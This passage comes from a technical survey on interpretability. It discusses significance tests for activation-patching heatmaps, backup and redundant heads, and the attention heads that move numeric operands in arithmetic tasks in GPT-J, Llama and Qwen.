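The two-standard-deviation rule that Zhang and Nanda used to detect heads spares researchers from judging colours by eye, but it identifies outliers and does not test significance. If the scores were normally distributed, about 4.6% of them would lie that far from the mean whether or not any head mattered. That would be about 47 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1-8B, roughly half of them on the helpful side, and 6 or 7 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small.

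On the task with names, Zhang and Nanda detected seven heads with number-style replacement and logit difference, about as many as expected by chance. Their evidence that these detections were real is that all seven heads belonged to the circuit Wang and colleagues had already mapped, but a researcher tracing numbers in a new model has no such map to check against.

Real scores are far from normally distributed, which causes the opposite error. Suppose 10 of the 1,024 heads score 0.30 and the rest score 0. The ten strong heads raise the standard deviation to about 0.03 and the threshold to about 0.06, so a head with a real effect of 0.05 would go undetected.

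The spread between heads also doesn't measure how reliable each average is. If a head's score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3, its average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.03. If none of 1,024 independent heads had any effect, the highest average would still typically be about 0.10. A single pale cell near 0.10 is therefore weak evidence of an effect, even if it is the brightest in the panel.

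Wessel used a permutation test that accounts for the number of heads. For each pair of prompts, she flipped the sign of all the scores together with a probability of one half. She then recalculated every head's average and recorded the highest one in the grid. She repeated this 5,000 times and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these maxima. If no head had any effect, there would be about a 5% chance that one or more would pass. The same threshold applies to every head and depends mostly on the heads whose scores vary the most, so the test can miss a weak but consistent head.

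Selecting heads and measuring their effects on the same prompts exaggerates those effects, because the highest averages are partly due to chance. Gandikota and colleagues avoided this by testing their 16 chosen heads on new prompt pairs.

An average can also hide heads that matter only on some prompts. A head that scores 0.5 when a sum requires carrying a ten, and 0 otherwise, averages 0.1 if a fifth of the sums need a carry. A head that scores 0.3 when the first number is larger and -0.3 when the second is larger averages 0 if the two cases are equally common. Separate panels for each kind of prompt would reveal both heads.

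### Dark cells and the direction of the test

A dark cell may belong to a head that the model uses. To see how, it helps to compare restoration with the opposite experiment, in which the researcher starts from the clean run and inserts one head's corrupted output. The share of the gap that this destroys is

$$B(\ell,h) = \frac{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{broken}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corr}}}$$

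where $D_{\text{broken}}$ is the logit difference after the insertion. Consider two heads, A and B, that jointly determine the answer. There are three simple ways in which they could combine:

| How A and B combine | Score for restoring A alone | Score for corrupting A alone |
|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both | 0 | 1 |
| Either one is enough | 1 | 0 |
| Their effects add equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |

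In the first row, restoring A leaves the answer wrong because B is still corrupted, while corrupting A in the clean run breaks the answer. In the second row, restoring A brings the answer back, while corrupting A in the clean run does nothing because B is still clean. A restoration heatmap therefore does not show heads that depend on each other, and a heatmap made by corrupting heads in the clean run does not show heads that can replace each other.

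Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the first case with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words. If the corrupted prompt replaces both words with random ones, restoring the head does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron brings back "Prize", so only the neuron shows up in the sweep. If the researcher replaces only "Nobel", "Peace" is already present and restoring the head also brings back "Prize".

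A head that helps carry a number can still have a dark cell. Corrupting one number at a time reduces this problem but does not remove it. Suppose one head carries the tens digit of the first operand in 25 + 7 = 32 and another carries the units digit. If 25 is replaced by 76, restoring the first head gives 26 + 7 = 33, and restoring the second gives 75 + 7 = 82. Neither gives 32, so both cells may be fairly dark even though the two heads together carry the whole number. Some heads also have an effect only if the researcher restores part of the residual stream with them.

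Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call the three cases AND, OR and ADDER gates. They point out that most methods for finding circuits insert corrupted outputs into clean runs, and so can miss redundant parts. They therefore also restore clean outputs in corrupted runs. A connection between components belongs to an AND gate if it matters only when corrupted, an OR gate if it matters only when restored, and an ADDER gate if it matters in both experiments.

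Chen and colleagues checked the classification in GPT-2 small on the task with names by removing one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one had little effect, and for ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while AND gates typically joined heads with different functions. The classification depends on the chosen threshold. If one experiment yields a much longer list of connections than the other, some ADDER gates are misclassified, so they kept the two lists about equally long.

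Patching heads in both directions requires a second sweep, which doubles the number of runs. When the model depends on two heads jointly, the second heatmap shows two bright cells where the first shows none.

### Backup heads

Some heads contribute little until another head fails. Researchers find them by ablation, which means removing a component's contribution, for example by setting its output to zero. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three name movers in GPT-2 small changes the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28 because eight known backup heads compensate. Ablating the three together with their backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

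On a heatmap of the intact model, a completely dormant backup head can look exactly like an irrelevant one. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on a head's own behaviour in the intact model can always distinguish the two. Their method ablates each candidate head with the main heads present and again with them removed, then ranks the candidates by how much their effect grows.

They measured the ranking by the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, where 0.5 is chance. Their method reached 0.941 on the eight known backups, and the best score based on the intact model, a version of AtP\*, reached 0.665. As a control, they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage to the model. The backups then ranked no better than chance (0.40 on average), so the method had detected a response to the loss of those particular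 name movers.

Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups switch on. They varied the strength $\lambda$ of the signal from a main component, from 1 (its clean value) through 0 (no difference between the two prompts) to −1 (its value on the opposite prompt). Within this range, the contribution of a later component $r$ followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

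A component with negative $\gamma_r$ pulls against the main signal in proportion to the signal's strength. When ablation removes the signal, the pull disappears too, which looks like a repair. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed this proportional relationship, and all seven pulled against the signal. In four larger models judging whether statements were true, 68 of 81 smaller components had a reliable slope, 52 of them negative. Ahmad and colleagues had selected those components for writing words related to truth or falsehood, so the ratio may not hold for others.

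The two accounts predict different colours. A dormant backup should leave a cell near zero, while a head that steadily opposes the main signal should leave a negative one, because its clean output includes that opposition. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, some negative cells in a number heatmap belong to heads that would appear to help if the researcher ablated the main heads.

Redundancy also occurs in recent models and in units larger than heads. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched for small sets of layers that are enough to process a name so that the model can recall a fact about it. They found a second, different set for 80.1% of facts in Llama 3.1 8B and 82.7% in Qwen3 8B. The second sets were deeper in the model, and it is unclear whether the model uses them without an intervention.

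### Restoring heads together and learning gates

Restoring the top 5, 10 or 20 heads at once and plotting the combined score against the number of heads can reveal heads that work jointly. If the combined score is far above the sum of the single scores, some of the heads depend on each other. If it stops rising after two or three heads, the rest probably duplicate them. This test can miss a pair of heads that each score zero alone, because neither would be among the top heads.

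Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, avoid testing heads one at a time. They multiply each head's output $z$ by a gate between 0 and 1, freeze the model's weights, and train all the gates together to make the correct text more probable. They minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x;\, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\ell,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell,h})$$

The first term rewards correct predictions. The second, in which $\sigma^{-1}$ is a clipped inverse sigmoid, pushes every gate gently towards 1 if $\lambda$ is positive and towards 0 if it is negative. Nam and colleagues first train the gates without this push, then continue from that point twice, once with a positive $\lambda$ and once with a negative one. A head helps with the task if its gate stays open when pushed towards 0, interferes if its gate stays closed when pushed towards 1, and is irrelevant if its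 gate follows the push both ways. Training takes minutes because each head has only one number to learn.

Nam and colleagues repeated the training with ten random seeds on Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On syntax tasks, between 68% and 73% of heads counted as helpful in at least one run, but at most 1.5% did in every run. On mathematical problems, between 18% and 38% were helpful in every run. They conclude that the models contain several different sets of heads that are each sufficient, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. Diffuse heatmaps may therefore be more common for mathematics, although the problems required written reasoning and were much harder than adding 25 and 7.

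Nam and colleagues describe single-head restoration as precise but not very sensitive, meaning that the heads it identifies are usually relevant but it may miss many others. In one of the Llama models, the heads it identified had significantly higher gate scores than the rest, though the comparison was generous because it used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 runs.

Gates do not replace head tracing for numbers, because an open gate shows that a head helps the model do the task but not what the head carries. A head that only signals that the answer is a number could receive an open gate but would score close to zero under number replacement.

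### Controls for bright cells

Bright cells need checking too. The simplest control is to restore the same number of randomly chosen heads at the same position. In Wessel's experiment with one example in the prompt, restoring the selected heads raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B on one pattern from 59.5% to 94.5%, while restoring random heads raised it to 66.5%. The selected heads clearly had more effect, but restoring almost any heads would have given about 7 of the 35 points gained. Drawing the random heads from the same layers, as Gandikota and colleagues did, is a stricter control because a head's layer limits how much influence it can have.

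Other controls change the donor, which is the prompt that supplies the clean outputs. Wessel used donors that followed the same pattern but contained entirely different tokens. In Llama, one group of heads raised accuracy to 83% with either donor, so these heads carried the pattern and not the particular tokens. In Gemma 2-2B, the new tokens reduced accuracy from 70.5% to 54%, which suggests that the heads also carried something about the tokens.

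A researcher can keep the number 25 and change the words around it. If the effect remains, the head's output represents the number in a form that does not depend on the sentence.

A third donor prompt, with the same answer but different operands, helps distinguish a head that carries an operand from one that carries the result. Suppose the corrupted prompt is "The sum of 40 and 7 is", and restoring a head from "The sum of 25 and 7 is" brings back 32. The researcher then repeats the experiment with the donor "The sum of 14 and 18 is", whose answer is also 32. If the head carries the first operand, the model should now answer 14 + 7 = 21. If the model answers 32 again, the head carries the result.

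*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows why such controls matter. Quirke studied heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ablating head 0 of layer 0 damaged the model's arithmetic with clock times, and restoring the head's output in the same prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Moving the output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log probability of the donor's answer by 1.209. A donor that asked for the same operation as the receiving prompt raised it by 1.338, so the head had carried something general about the context, not the instruction to add.

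None of the heads that Quirke tested in this way transferred the requested operation cleanly. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations, and he had no known transferable head to confirm that the test could detect one. He was also asking whether heads carry an operation rather than an operand.

Even after these controls, a bright cell shows that the head's clean output is sufficient to shift the answer, with these prompts and with the rest of the prompt intact, but not that the model needs the head. Testing that requires damaging the head in a clean run, and a backup may then compensate for the damage. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* therefore tests the two separately. It ranks heads by the estimated effect of restoring them, then removes progressively larger sets of them on clean prompts to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

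A set of heads that restores the whole answer can also be incomplete, because restoring a single stage of the route can be enough. In Heimersheim and Nanda's hypothetical "Nobel Peace" circuit, restoring two connections brings back "Prize", but keeping the answer intact while corrupting everything else requires three.

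## Heads that carry operands in arithmetic

To complete "The sum of 25 and 7 is", a model must either bring both operands to the last token or combine them earlier and move the result there. Researchers have tried to find out which happens and which heads move the information, starting with whole attention layers.

### Attention layers and MLPs in GPT-J

Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-J, which has 28 layers, arithmetic questions in six wordings for each of the four basic operations. Each prompt opened with two worked examples, and the model answered 67.8% of the questions correctly. For each wording and operation, they sampled 50 pairs of questions with different operands. They then copied the output of one attention layer or one MLP, at one token position, from the model's run on one question into its run on the other.

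The first layer's MLP had a large effect at the operand tokens, as expected, since those tokens differ between the questions. At the last token, attention had a large effect in layers 11 to 18, and the MLPs had a large effect around layer 20.

To separate the effects of the operands from those of the answer, Stolfo and colleagues also used the same-result pairs described earlier. The effect of attention at the last token peaked at layer 13 in both experiments, but the MLPs with the largest effects there were in layers 19 and 20 when the results differed and in layers 14 to 18 when they were equal.

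They summarised the change with a measure called relative importance. It compares the last-token MLPs in the second half of the model, $\mathcal{M}_{\text{late}}$, with all the MLPs at all positions, $\mathcal{M}$:

$$\text{RI} = \frac{\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}_{\text{late}}} \log(\text{IE}(m)+1)}{\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \log(\text{IE}(m)+1)}$$

In GPT-J this share was 40.2% when the results differed and 4.4% when they were equal. The corresponding shares were 43.2% and 5.8% in Pythia 2.8B, and 36.1% and 7.5% in LLaMA 7B. The sums cover only MLPs, so these are not shares of the whole model's effect. Stolfo and colleagues concluded that attention moves the operands to the last token and that the MLPs there compute the answer.

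The order of the layers fits this account. In GPT-J, the attention and MLP of each layer process the same input in parallel, so only MLPs from layer 14 onwards can use what attention retrieved in layer 13. The MLPs that responded to the operands even when the result stayed the same start at layer 14.

The late MLPs also mattered much less when the model only had to look up a number. Stolfo and colleagues used prompts that list how many Paul has of two kinds of object and then ask for one of the counts. The answer was again a number, but the late MLPs' share was 8.7%.

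None of this shows how many heads do the transport. GPT-J has 16 heads per layer, so layers 11 to 18 contain 128 candidates.

### Operand heads and operator heads in Llama 2

In *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (2024), Wei Zhang, Wan and colleagues built 10,000 addition sentences from 36 templates, such as "The addition of 3 and 5 equals to", and kept those that Llama 2 7B completed correctly. They then applied path patching to the heads one at a time, at the last token, and recorded the percentage change in the right answer's logit.

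Fewer than 5% of the model's 1,024 heads had a notable effect, and most of these were in layers 12 to 17. Corrupting head 22 of layer 12 lowered the correct answer's logit by 14.0%. That head and head 11 of layer 13 attend mainly to the operands. Other heads, such as head 2 of layer 14, attend more to the symbol or word for the operation.

This result is limited evidence about numbers because the corruption left them unchanged, turning "42 plus 34 is equal to" into "42 nothing 34 is equal to". A head that copied 42 in any context would have had the same output in both runs and shown no effect. The large effect of head 22 therefore shows that its output depends on whether the sentence calls for a calculation. The claim that it also transmits the value 42 is an inference from its attention weights, which, as explained earlier, don't show what a head copies.

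Other evidence from the same study makes this inference plausible. The researchers compared the vector that enters each MLP at the last token with the vectors the model uses to output the two operands. The similarity was close to zero before layer 12, rose sharply from layer 12 to layer 17 and then declined. The operands seem to reach the last token in the layers where the important heads are.

When the researchers replaced the highest-ranked heads' outputs with averages from the corrupted sentences, accuracy fell by about 70%. Doing the same to random heads lowered it by no more than about 2%. On SVAMP, a set of short word problems, disabling the highest-ranked heads lowered accuracy from 34.7% to 11.8%.

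They also trained only the 32 highest-ranked heads on mathematics problems. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 14.6% to 27.4%, compared with 24.6% after training the whole model. Their main comparison was with full training, not with training 32 random heads, so it doesn't show how much the choice of heads contributed. This matters because Hase and colleagues found that tracing was a poor guide to where to edit facts.

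### The number helix

To identify what a head carries, we need to know how the model represents numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed a description in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, based on GPT-J's residual stream after the first layer for the numbers 0 to 360. Parts of the vector repeated with periods of 2, 5 and 10 as the number increased. For numbers below 100, the first principal component rose almost linearly with the number.

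They combined the two findings into a generalised helix, which is a set of circles joined to one straight line. The vector for a number $a$ is

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\,B(a)^{\top}, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right]$$

$B(a)$ contains nine numbers, one for the line and two for each of the four circles. The matrix $C$, fitted by regression, maps them into the residual stream.

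25 sits halfway round the circle with period 10, at the same point as 5, 15 and 35. It sits with the odd numbers on the circle with period 2, with the multiples of 5 on the circle with period 5, and a quarter of the way round the circle with period 100. 25 and 35 differ only on the circle with period 100 and the line. The circle with period 10 is the same units-digit code that Levy and Geva found in Llama 3 8B.

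To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a prompt with a different first operand, replaced the vector at that operand with the helix for the original number, and measured how far the logit of the original sum rose. Over 100 pairs of prompts, the helix raised it by 7.21 in the best layer, compared with 8.34 for the model's real vector. A polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. When they shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, the fitted helix had no causal effect.

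The helix is probably an incomplete description, though. On three of five other tasks, including integer division by 5, a general-purpose compression to nine dimensions worked better.

A helix allows addition by rotation, as on a clock face. With a period of 10, the 25 sits at 180° and the 7 at 252°. Together they make 432°, or 72° after a full turn, and 72° is the position of 2, the last digit of 32. The same rule applies to every circle:

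$$\cos\tfrac{2\pi(a+b)}{T} = \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\cos\tfrac{2\pi b}{T} - \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\sin\tfrac{2\pi b}{T}$$

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm. They suggest that the circles protect the model from small errors. The best-fitting straight line in GPT-J's vectors fitted almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.997$), but adding numbers along it got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. They could not isolate the multiplication of cosines and sines inside the model, so the evidence for the Clock algorithm is that the sum's helix appears at the last token and that transplanting it works.

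### Sorting the heads of GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark next restored each of GPT-J's 448 heads at the last token, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and ranked the heads by total effect. Restoring the top 17 together achieved 80% of the effect of restoring all 448, and restoring the top 20 achieved 83.9%.

They sorted these twenty heads by two properties. One was how much of the head's effect reached the logits directly (DE, measured by path patching) as a share of its total effect (TE). The other was how much of the total effect survived when they replaced the head's output with a fitted helix. Writing $E_{a,b}$ for the effect that survives with helices for the two operands, $E_{a+b}$ with a helix for the sum, and $E_{\text{all}}$ with all three, the scores are

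$$c_{a,b} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{DE}}{\text{TE}}\right)\frac{E_{a,b}}{E_{\text{all}}}, \qquad c_{a+b} = \frac{\text{DE}}{\text{TE}}\cdot\frac{E_{a+b}}{E_{\text{all}}}$$

Suppose a tenth of a head's effect is direct, the operand helices recover 0.9 of the fitted effect, and the sum helix recovers 0.3. The head scores 0.81 as an operand head and 0.03 as a result head. Kantamneni and Tegmark labelled each head by its higher score, but called the four heads with the lowest such scores "mixed".

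| Group | Heads | Layers | Attend mostly to | Write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operand heads | 11 | 9–14, and one each in 16 and 18 | The operands | Operand helices, which later MLPs use |
| Mixed heads | 4 | 15–18 | The operands and the last token | Helices for the operands and the sum |
| Result heads | 5 | 24–26, and one in 19 | The last token | The sum helix, straight to the logits |

As a check, they replaced each head's output with only what its group is supposed to write. The twenty heads kept almost 80% of their joint effect.

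The result heads read a sum that earlier MLPs have already computed, so a quarter of the heads that matter most in GPT-J's addition do not fetch an operand.

The MLPs again do most of the computing. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Stolfo and colleagues found a closely matching division with a different measure.

The sorting doesn't distinguish heads by which operand they carry, because the operand score uses both helices at once. A head that carries only the 25 and a head that carries both numbers would fall into the same group.

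The result is also weaker outside GPT-J. In Llama 3.1-8B, helices fit the vectors at the operand tokens well, but the helix for the sum had less effect at the last token. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama's more complicated MLPs use other methods as well.

### An operand that the prompt never states

A model can also infer an operand from examples. After "12→19#40→47#25→", the likely answer is 32, because each example adds 7, although 7 never appears as a separate number. In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads that carry this hidden number, $k$. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct five examples per prompt, with $k$ from 1 to 30 and starting numbers from 1 to 100. The model answered 87% correctly.

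For every head and every $k$, they averaged the head's output at the last token over 100 prompts that share $k$, so the average keeps $k$. They then took a prompt with no examples, "25→", and added a weighted sum of these averages to the residual stream a third of the way through the model, instead of restoring heads one at a time. If the added vector carries 7, the model should answer 32.

They learned one weight $c_h$ between 0 and 1 for each head by minimising

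$$\mathcal{L}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{k,x}\Big[\ell\big(x,\ x+k;\ \textstyle\sum_h c_h \bar{h}_k\big)\Big] + \lambda \lVert c \rVert_1$$

Here $\bar{h}_k$ is the head's average output for that $k$, and $\ell$ is the model's prediction error when $x + k$ is the right answer. The last term pushes unneeded weights to zero. It left 33 heads with weights above 0.2 and the other 991 with weights below 0.01.

Adding the outputs of these 33 heads gave an accuracy of 0.85, almost as high as with the examples. Hu and colleagues also tried the 33 heads with the highest average indirect effects, the one-at-a-time score that Todd and colleagues used. Those heads, 13 of which were also in the first set, reached only 0.31. The test favours the learned weights, because Hu and colleagues trained them for that task. Still, it suggests that the heads with the best individual scores are not necessarily the best set.

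Many of the 33 heads do not carry $k$. Hu and colleagues replaced a head's average for one $k$ with its average over all values of $k$, which keeps anything the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a number. When they did this to 30 of the 33 heads, accuracy was still 0.79. The other three were heads 1 and 2 of layer 15 and head 6 of layer 13.

These heads were also largely necessary. When Hu and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with their overall averages on ordinary five-example prompts, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.43. When they did the same to 20 random sets of three heads from the other 30, accuracy stayed at 0.86 or above in 95% of the sets.

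Each of the three heads writes $k$ into a small part of its 128-entry output. Six directions account for 97% of the variation between values of $k$, and keeping only those directions lowered accuracy only from 0.79 to 0.76. In head 2 of layer 15, the values along these directions repeat with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. Hu and colleagues interpret four of the directions as a code for the units digit and the other two as a code for the rough size. When they kept only the four units directions of this head, the model usually got the last digit right even when the answer as a whole was wrong. Removing those four usually made the last digit wrong. The code resembles the helix, but it appears in the outputs of individual heads.

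Head 2 of layer 15 reads mostly from the answers in the examples, such as "19" and "47". What it extracts from each answer matches the difference between that answer and its starting number, even when the five examples use different values of $k$. The model must therefore have subtracted 12 from 19 at the token "19" before layer 15, and the head gathers the five copies of this operand.

The same kind of learning can involve much later heads. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined off-by-one addition, in which the examples in the prompt give sums that are one too high. In Llama 2 7B, path patching showed that the heads supplying the extra 1 are in layers 29 to 31, the last three. The difference may arise because the extra 1 applies to a sum that the model must already have computed, whereas the $k$ in Hu and colleagues' task has to arrive before the addition.

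### Which layers move the operands in Llama 3

The head studies above show which heads matter at the last token, but not whether the model also needs to exchange information between other tokens. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tested this by blocking as much communication between tokens as possible in Llama-3-8B, on problems such as 42 + 20 − 15 with operands from 0 to 100.

They first kept information from moving between tokens in the early layers. For the "42", they ran the model on many problems with 42 in that position and random numbers in the others, and averaged the vector at "42" after a given number of layers. This average represents 42 and the general form of the problem, but nothing specific about the 20 or the 15. They replaced the real vector at every token with such an average and ran the remaining layers.

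Accuracy held when the replacement ran through layer 14, counting from 0, but collapsed when it also covered layer 15. Stopping every token except the last from reading any other number did no harm. Letting the last token read the others in only layers 15 and 16 was enough. The restricted model solved 99.5% of the A + B + C problems that the full model solved.

That experiment shows that two layers are sufficient for these problems. Mamidanna and colleagues then tested whether they are necessary by blocking the last token's attention to the other tokens in the full model, one layer at a time. Blocking it in layer 15 caused a large drop in performance on every kind of problem tested, and blocking it in layer 16 did so on all but two kinds.

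Layers 15 and 16 have 64 heads between them. Starting from the restricted model, Mamidanna and colleagues repeatedly removed whichever head mattered least. On A + B + C problems, accuracy was still 95.5% after they had removed 59 heads. The last five removals were:

| Next head removed | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Layer 15, head 31 | 93.0% |
| Layer 16, head 1 | 64.5% |
| Layer 15, head 13 | 8.5% |
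| Layer 15, head 3 | 1.5% |
| Layer 16, head 21 | 0.5% |

At the last token, three of these heads attend to different operands, head 21 of layer 16 to the first, head 13 of layer 15 to the second and head 3 of layer 15 to the third. On heatmaps with one panel per operand, each head would probably be bright in a different panel. However, Mamidanna and colleagues relied on attention patterns and removals, and did not transplant a head's output from a problem with another number.

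The count of five heads applies to the restricted model, in which heads in other layers could not compensate. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) re-examined ten components of this circuit using AI agents that propose a role for a component and then test it by intervening. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of the ten correctly, including some that were causally redundant. One built on GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three in part. Both recovered the main structure of operand transfer. This is only partly independent confirmation because, as Khan and colleagues warn, agents may remember published findings about well-known circuits.

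How well the two-layer account holds also depends heavily on the prompt. The restricted model did as well as the full one on "The sum of A and B is" and on direct questions. Of the additions the full model solved, it solved 0.5% in word problems about cookies and 0.1% in short Python programs. In those prompts the model presumably has to work out which numbers to combine, which may require communication between other tokens or in other layers.

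### What happens after the transfer

Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, showed that once the last token has received the operands, it can finish the sum without further information from other tokens. The experiments used the base version of Llama-3-8B and sums of numbers up to 999. The prompt was "Calculate: a+b = ", and the answer was always a single token between 200 and 999.

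Yan copied residual stream vectors from one problem to another, either at the last token or at all the other tokens. Up to layer 16, copying the last token's vector never transferred the answer, while copying all the others did so about 99% of the time. From layer 17 onwards, copying the last token's vector always transferred the answer, and copying the others almost never did. Yan counts layers from 1, so layer 17 here is layer 16 in Mamidanna and colleagues' numbering.

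Yan then switched off attention at every position in a given layer and all later layers. Starting at layer 17 reduced accuracy to about zero, but starting at layer 18 left at least 99.9% of the answers correct. The last layer where attention was necessary was therefore layer 17, the same as in the other study.

They differ about the layer before it. Mamidanna and colleagues found that blocking attention in that layer did serious damage, while in Yan's experiment the last token's vector after that layer still had no effect on which sum the model gave. This may be because blocking attention removes everything a layer fetches, including information that all addition problems share, such as the plus sign. Swapping vectors between two addition problems changes only what differs between them.

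*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied where Llama-3.1-8B performs addition, both in plain sums and in questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The researchers trained a small set of directions in the residual stream so that swapping activations along only those directions between prompts changed one operand but not the other. At the last token, the "six" became available at layer 15. In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, either operand could be swapped with more than 95% accuracy just before the MLP of layer 18. Immediately after that MLP, accuracy for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 points, and the result appeared in its place.

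Only 28 neurons in that MLP, about 0.2% of its neurons, perform the addition for all the tasks. They write patterns with the periods of ordinary base-10 numbers, even when the question is about months. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues moved the result from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model usually answered February.

August must therefore behave like an 8 by the time it reaches layer 18. The swaps do not show whether a head delivers it in that form or an MLP at the last token converts it on arrival. They also show that the model can answer wrongly even when the operands arrive correctly. When the model gave the wrong month for questions such as "twenty months after October", Feucht and colleagues moved its internal result into an ordinary sum. In 63% of cases, the model then output the correct total (30 in this example).

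After the addition, the answer's digits have a more complicated code than a fixed direction for each digit. Yan looked for directions at the last token that separate sums with different tens digits. To turn 423 into 453, Yan subtracted the direction for a tens digit of 2 and added the direction for 5:

$$h' = h - \beta\,\hat{u}_{2} + \alpha\,\hat{u}_{5}$$

This worked when the directions came from sums with the same hundreds digit, 4. Directions from sums with another hundreds digit mostly failed, but they worked after Yan rotated them with a map learned from the data. Random rotations did not help. A head that reads the answer in the late layers may therefore respond differently to the same digit depending on the digit next to it. The edits also worked on two rewordings of the prompt but did much worse on a third.

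### Heads during written-out reasoning

All of these studies make the model answer at once. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) instead traced heads while a model wrote out its reasoning. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B and 32 word problems from SVAMP. The clean prompt led the model to reason in steps, and the corrupted prompt led it to answer immediately. They took each head's output at each word of the reasoning and inserted it just before the immediate answer.

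Inserting any single head did not move the model meaningfully towards the answer it gave after reasoning, but inserting many heads together did. Dura and colleagues grouped the source tokens by part of speech, with numbers as one group, and combined the three best heads from each group. Removing one such set cut accuracy on bare sums such as "14 + 312 =" from 34.38% to 9.38%, while removing random heads left it unchanged.

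This is weak evidence about operands. Both prompts pose the same problem with the same numbers, so comparing them measures what the reasoning adds, not what an operand contributes. The accuracies apply to heads from all the groups together. Removing a control set of heads, which Dura and colleagues chose by their response to random activations, also cut accuracy on bare sums, to 18.75% or 6.25% depending on the measure. Their method may therefore partly pick out heads whose removal does general damage.

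### Where the studies agree and differ

The four studies that identify particular operand heads in direct arithmetic found them in similar places:

| Study | Model | Heads | Layers, counting from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei Zhang, Wan and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Under 5% of 1,024, including operator heads | Mostly 12–17 of 32 |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | 11 operand heads of 448 | Mostly 9–14 of 28 |
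| Hu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3 of 1,024 | 13 and 15 of 32 |
| Mamidanna and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 5 of the 64 in two layers | 15 and 16 of 32 |

There are few of these heads, and they lie between about a third and just over half of the way through each model. The head counts are not comparable because each study used a different cutoff. Kantamneni and Tegmark kept enough heads to recover about 80% of a joint effect; Wei Zhang, Wan and colleagues counted heads that changed a logit by more than 5%; and Mamidanna and colleagues stopped near 95% accuracy.

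The studies agree on the last token partly because three of the four tested heads only there, so they could not have found an operand head that writes anywhere else. Mamidanna and colleagues give better evidence for the last token's role, because they cut off the other routes and found that the model could still do simple sums. But the restricted model's failures on word problems, and the subtraction that Hu and colleagues found at earlier tokens, show that the computation does not always happen only at the last token.

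Models also differ in how many layers they need to move the operands. Mamidanna and colleagues needed two layers of transfer in Llama 3, eight in GPT-J (layers 9 to 16) and seven in Pythia-6.9B. Even with those layers, the restricted versions of GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B solved only 64.7% and 62.0% of the additions that the full models solved. The GPT-J range includes all but one of Kantamneni and Tegmark's eleven operand heads, so two quite different methods point to the same part of that model.

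Within the Llama 3 family, by contrast, which heads carry an operand depends on where it comes from. The three heads that collect a hidden $k$ from examples are not among the five that survived longest on written-out sums, although both lists include heads in layer 15. Heads 1 and 2 of that layer also ranked high in Wessel's study of abstract patterns in Llama 3.1-8B, which involved no arithmetic. They may collect whatever the examples have in common, while heads such as 13 and 3 of the same layer read numbers directly from the problem.

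## Heads that carry numbers in comparison and sequence tasks

A model needs the exact values of 25 and 7 to add them, but it needs only their rough sizes to find the larger one, which it can then copy from the prompt. A head that helps with a comparison may therefore carry much less information than a number's exact value.

### One number in a maximum task

Hindupur and colleagues, who found the Qwen head described earlier, give the most complete trace of a number through a comparison. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct one worked example, "The maximum of 12 and 4 is 12", followed by a question such as "The maximum of 99 and 61 is". The model answers correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers.

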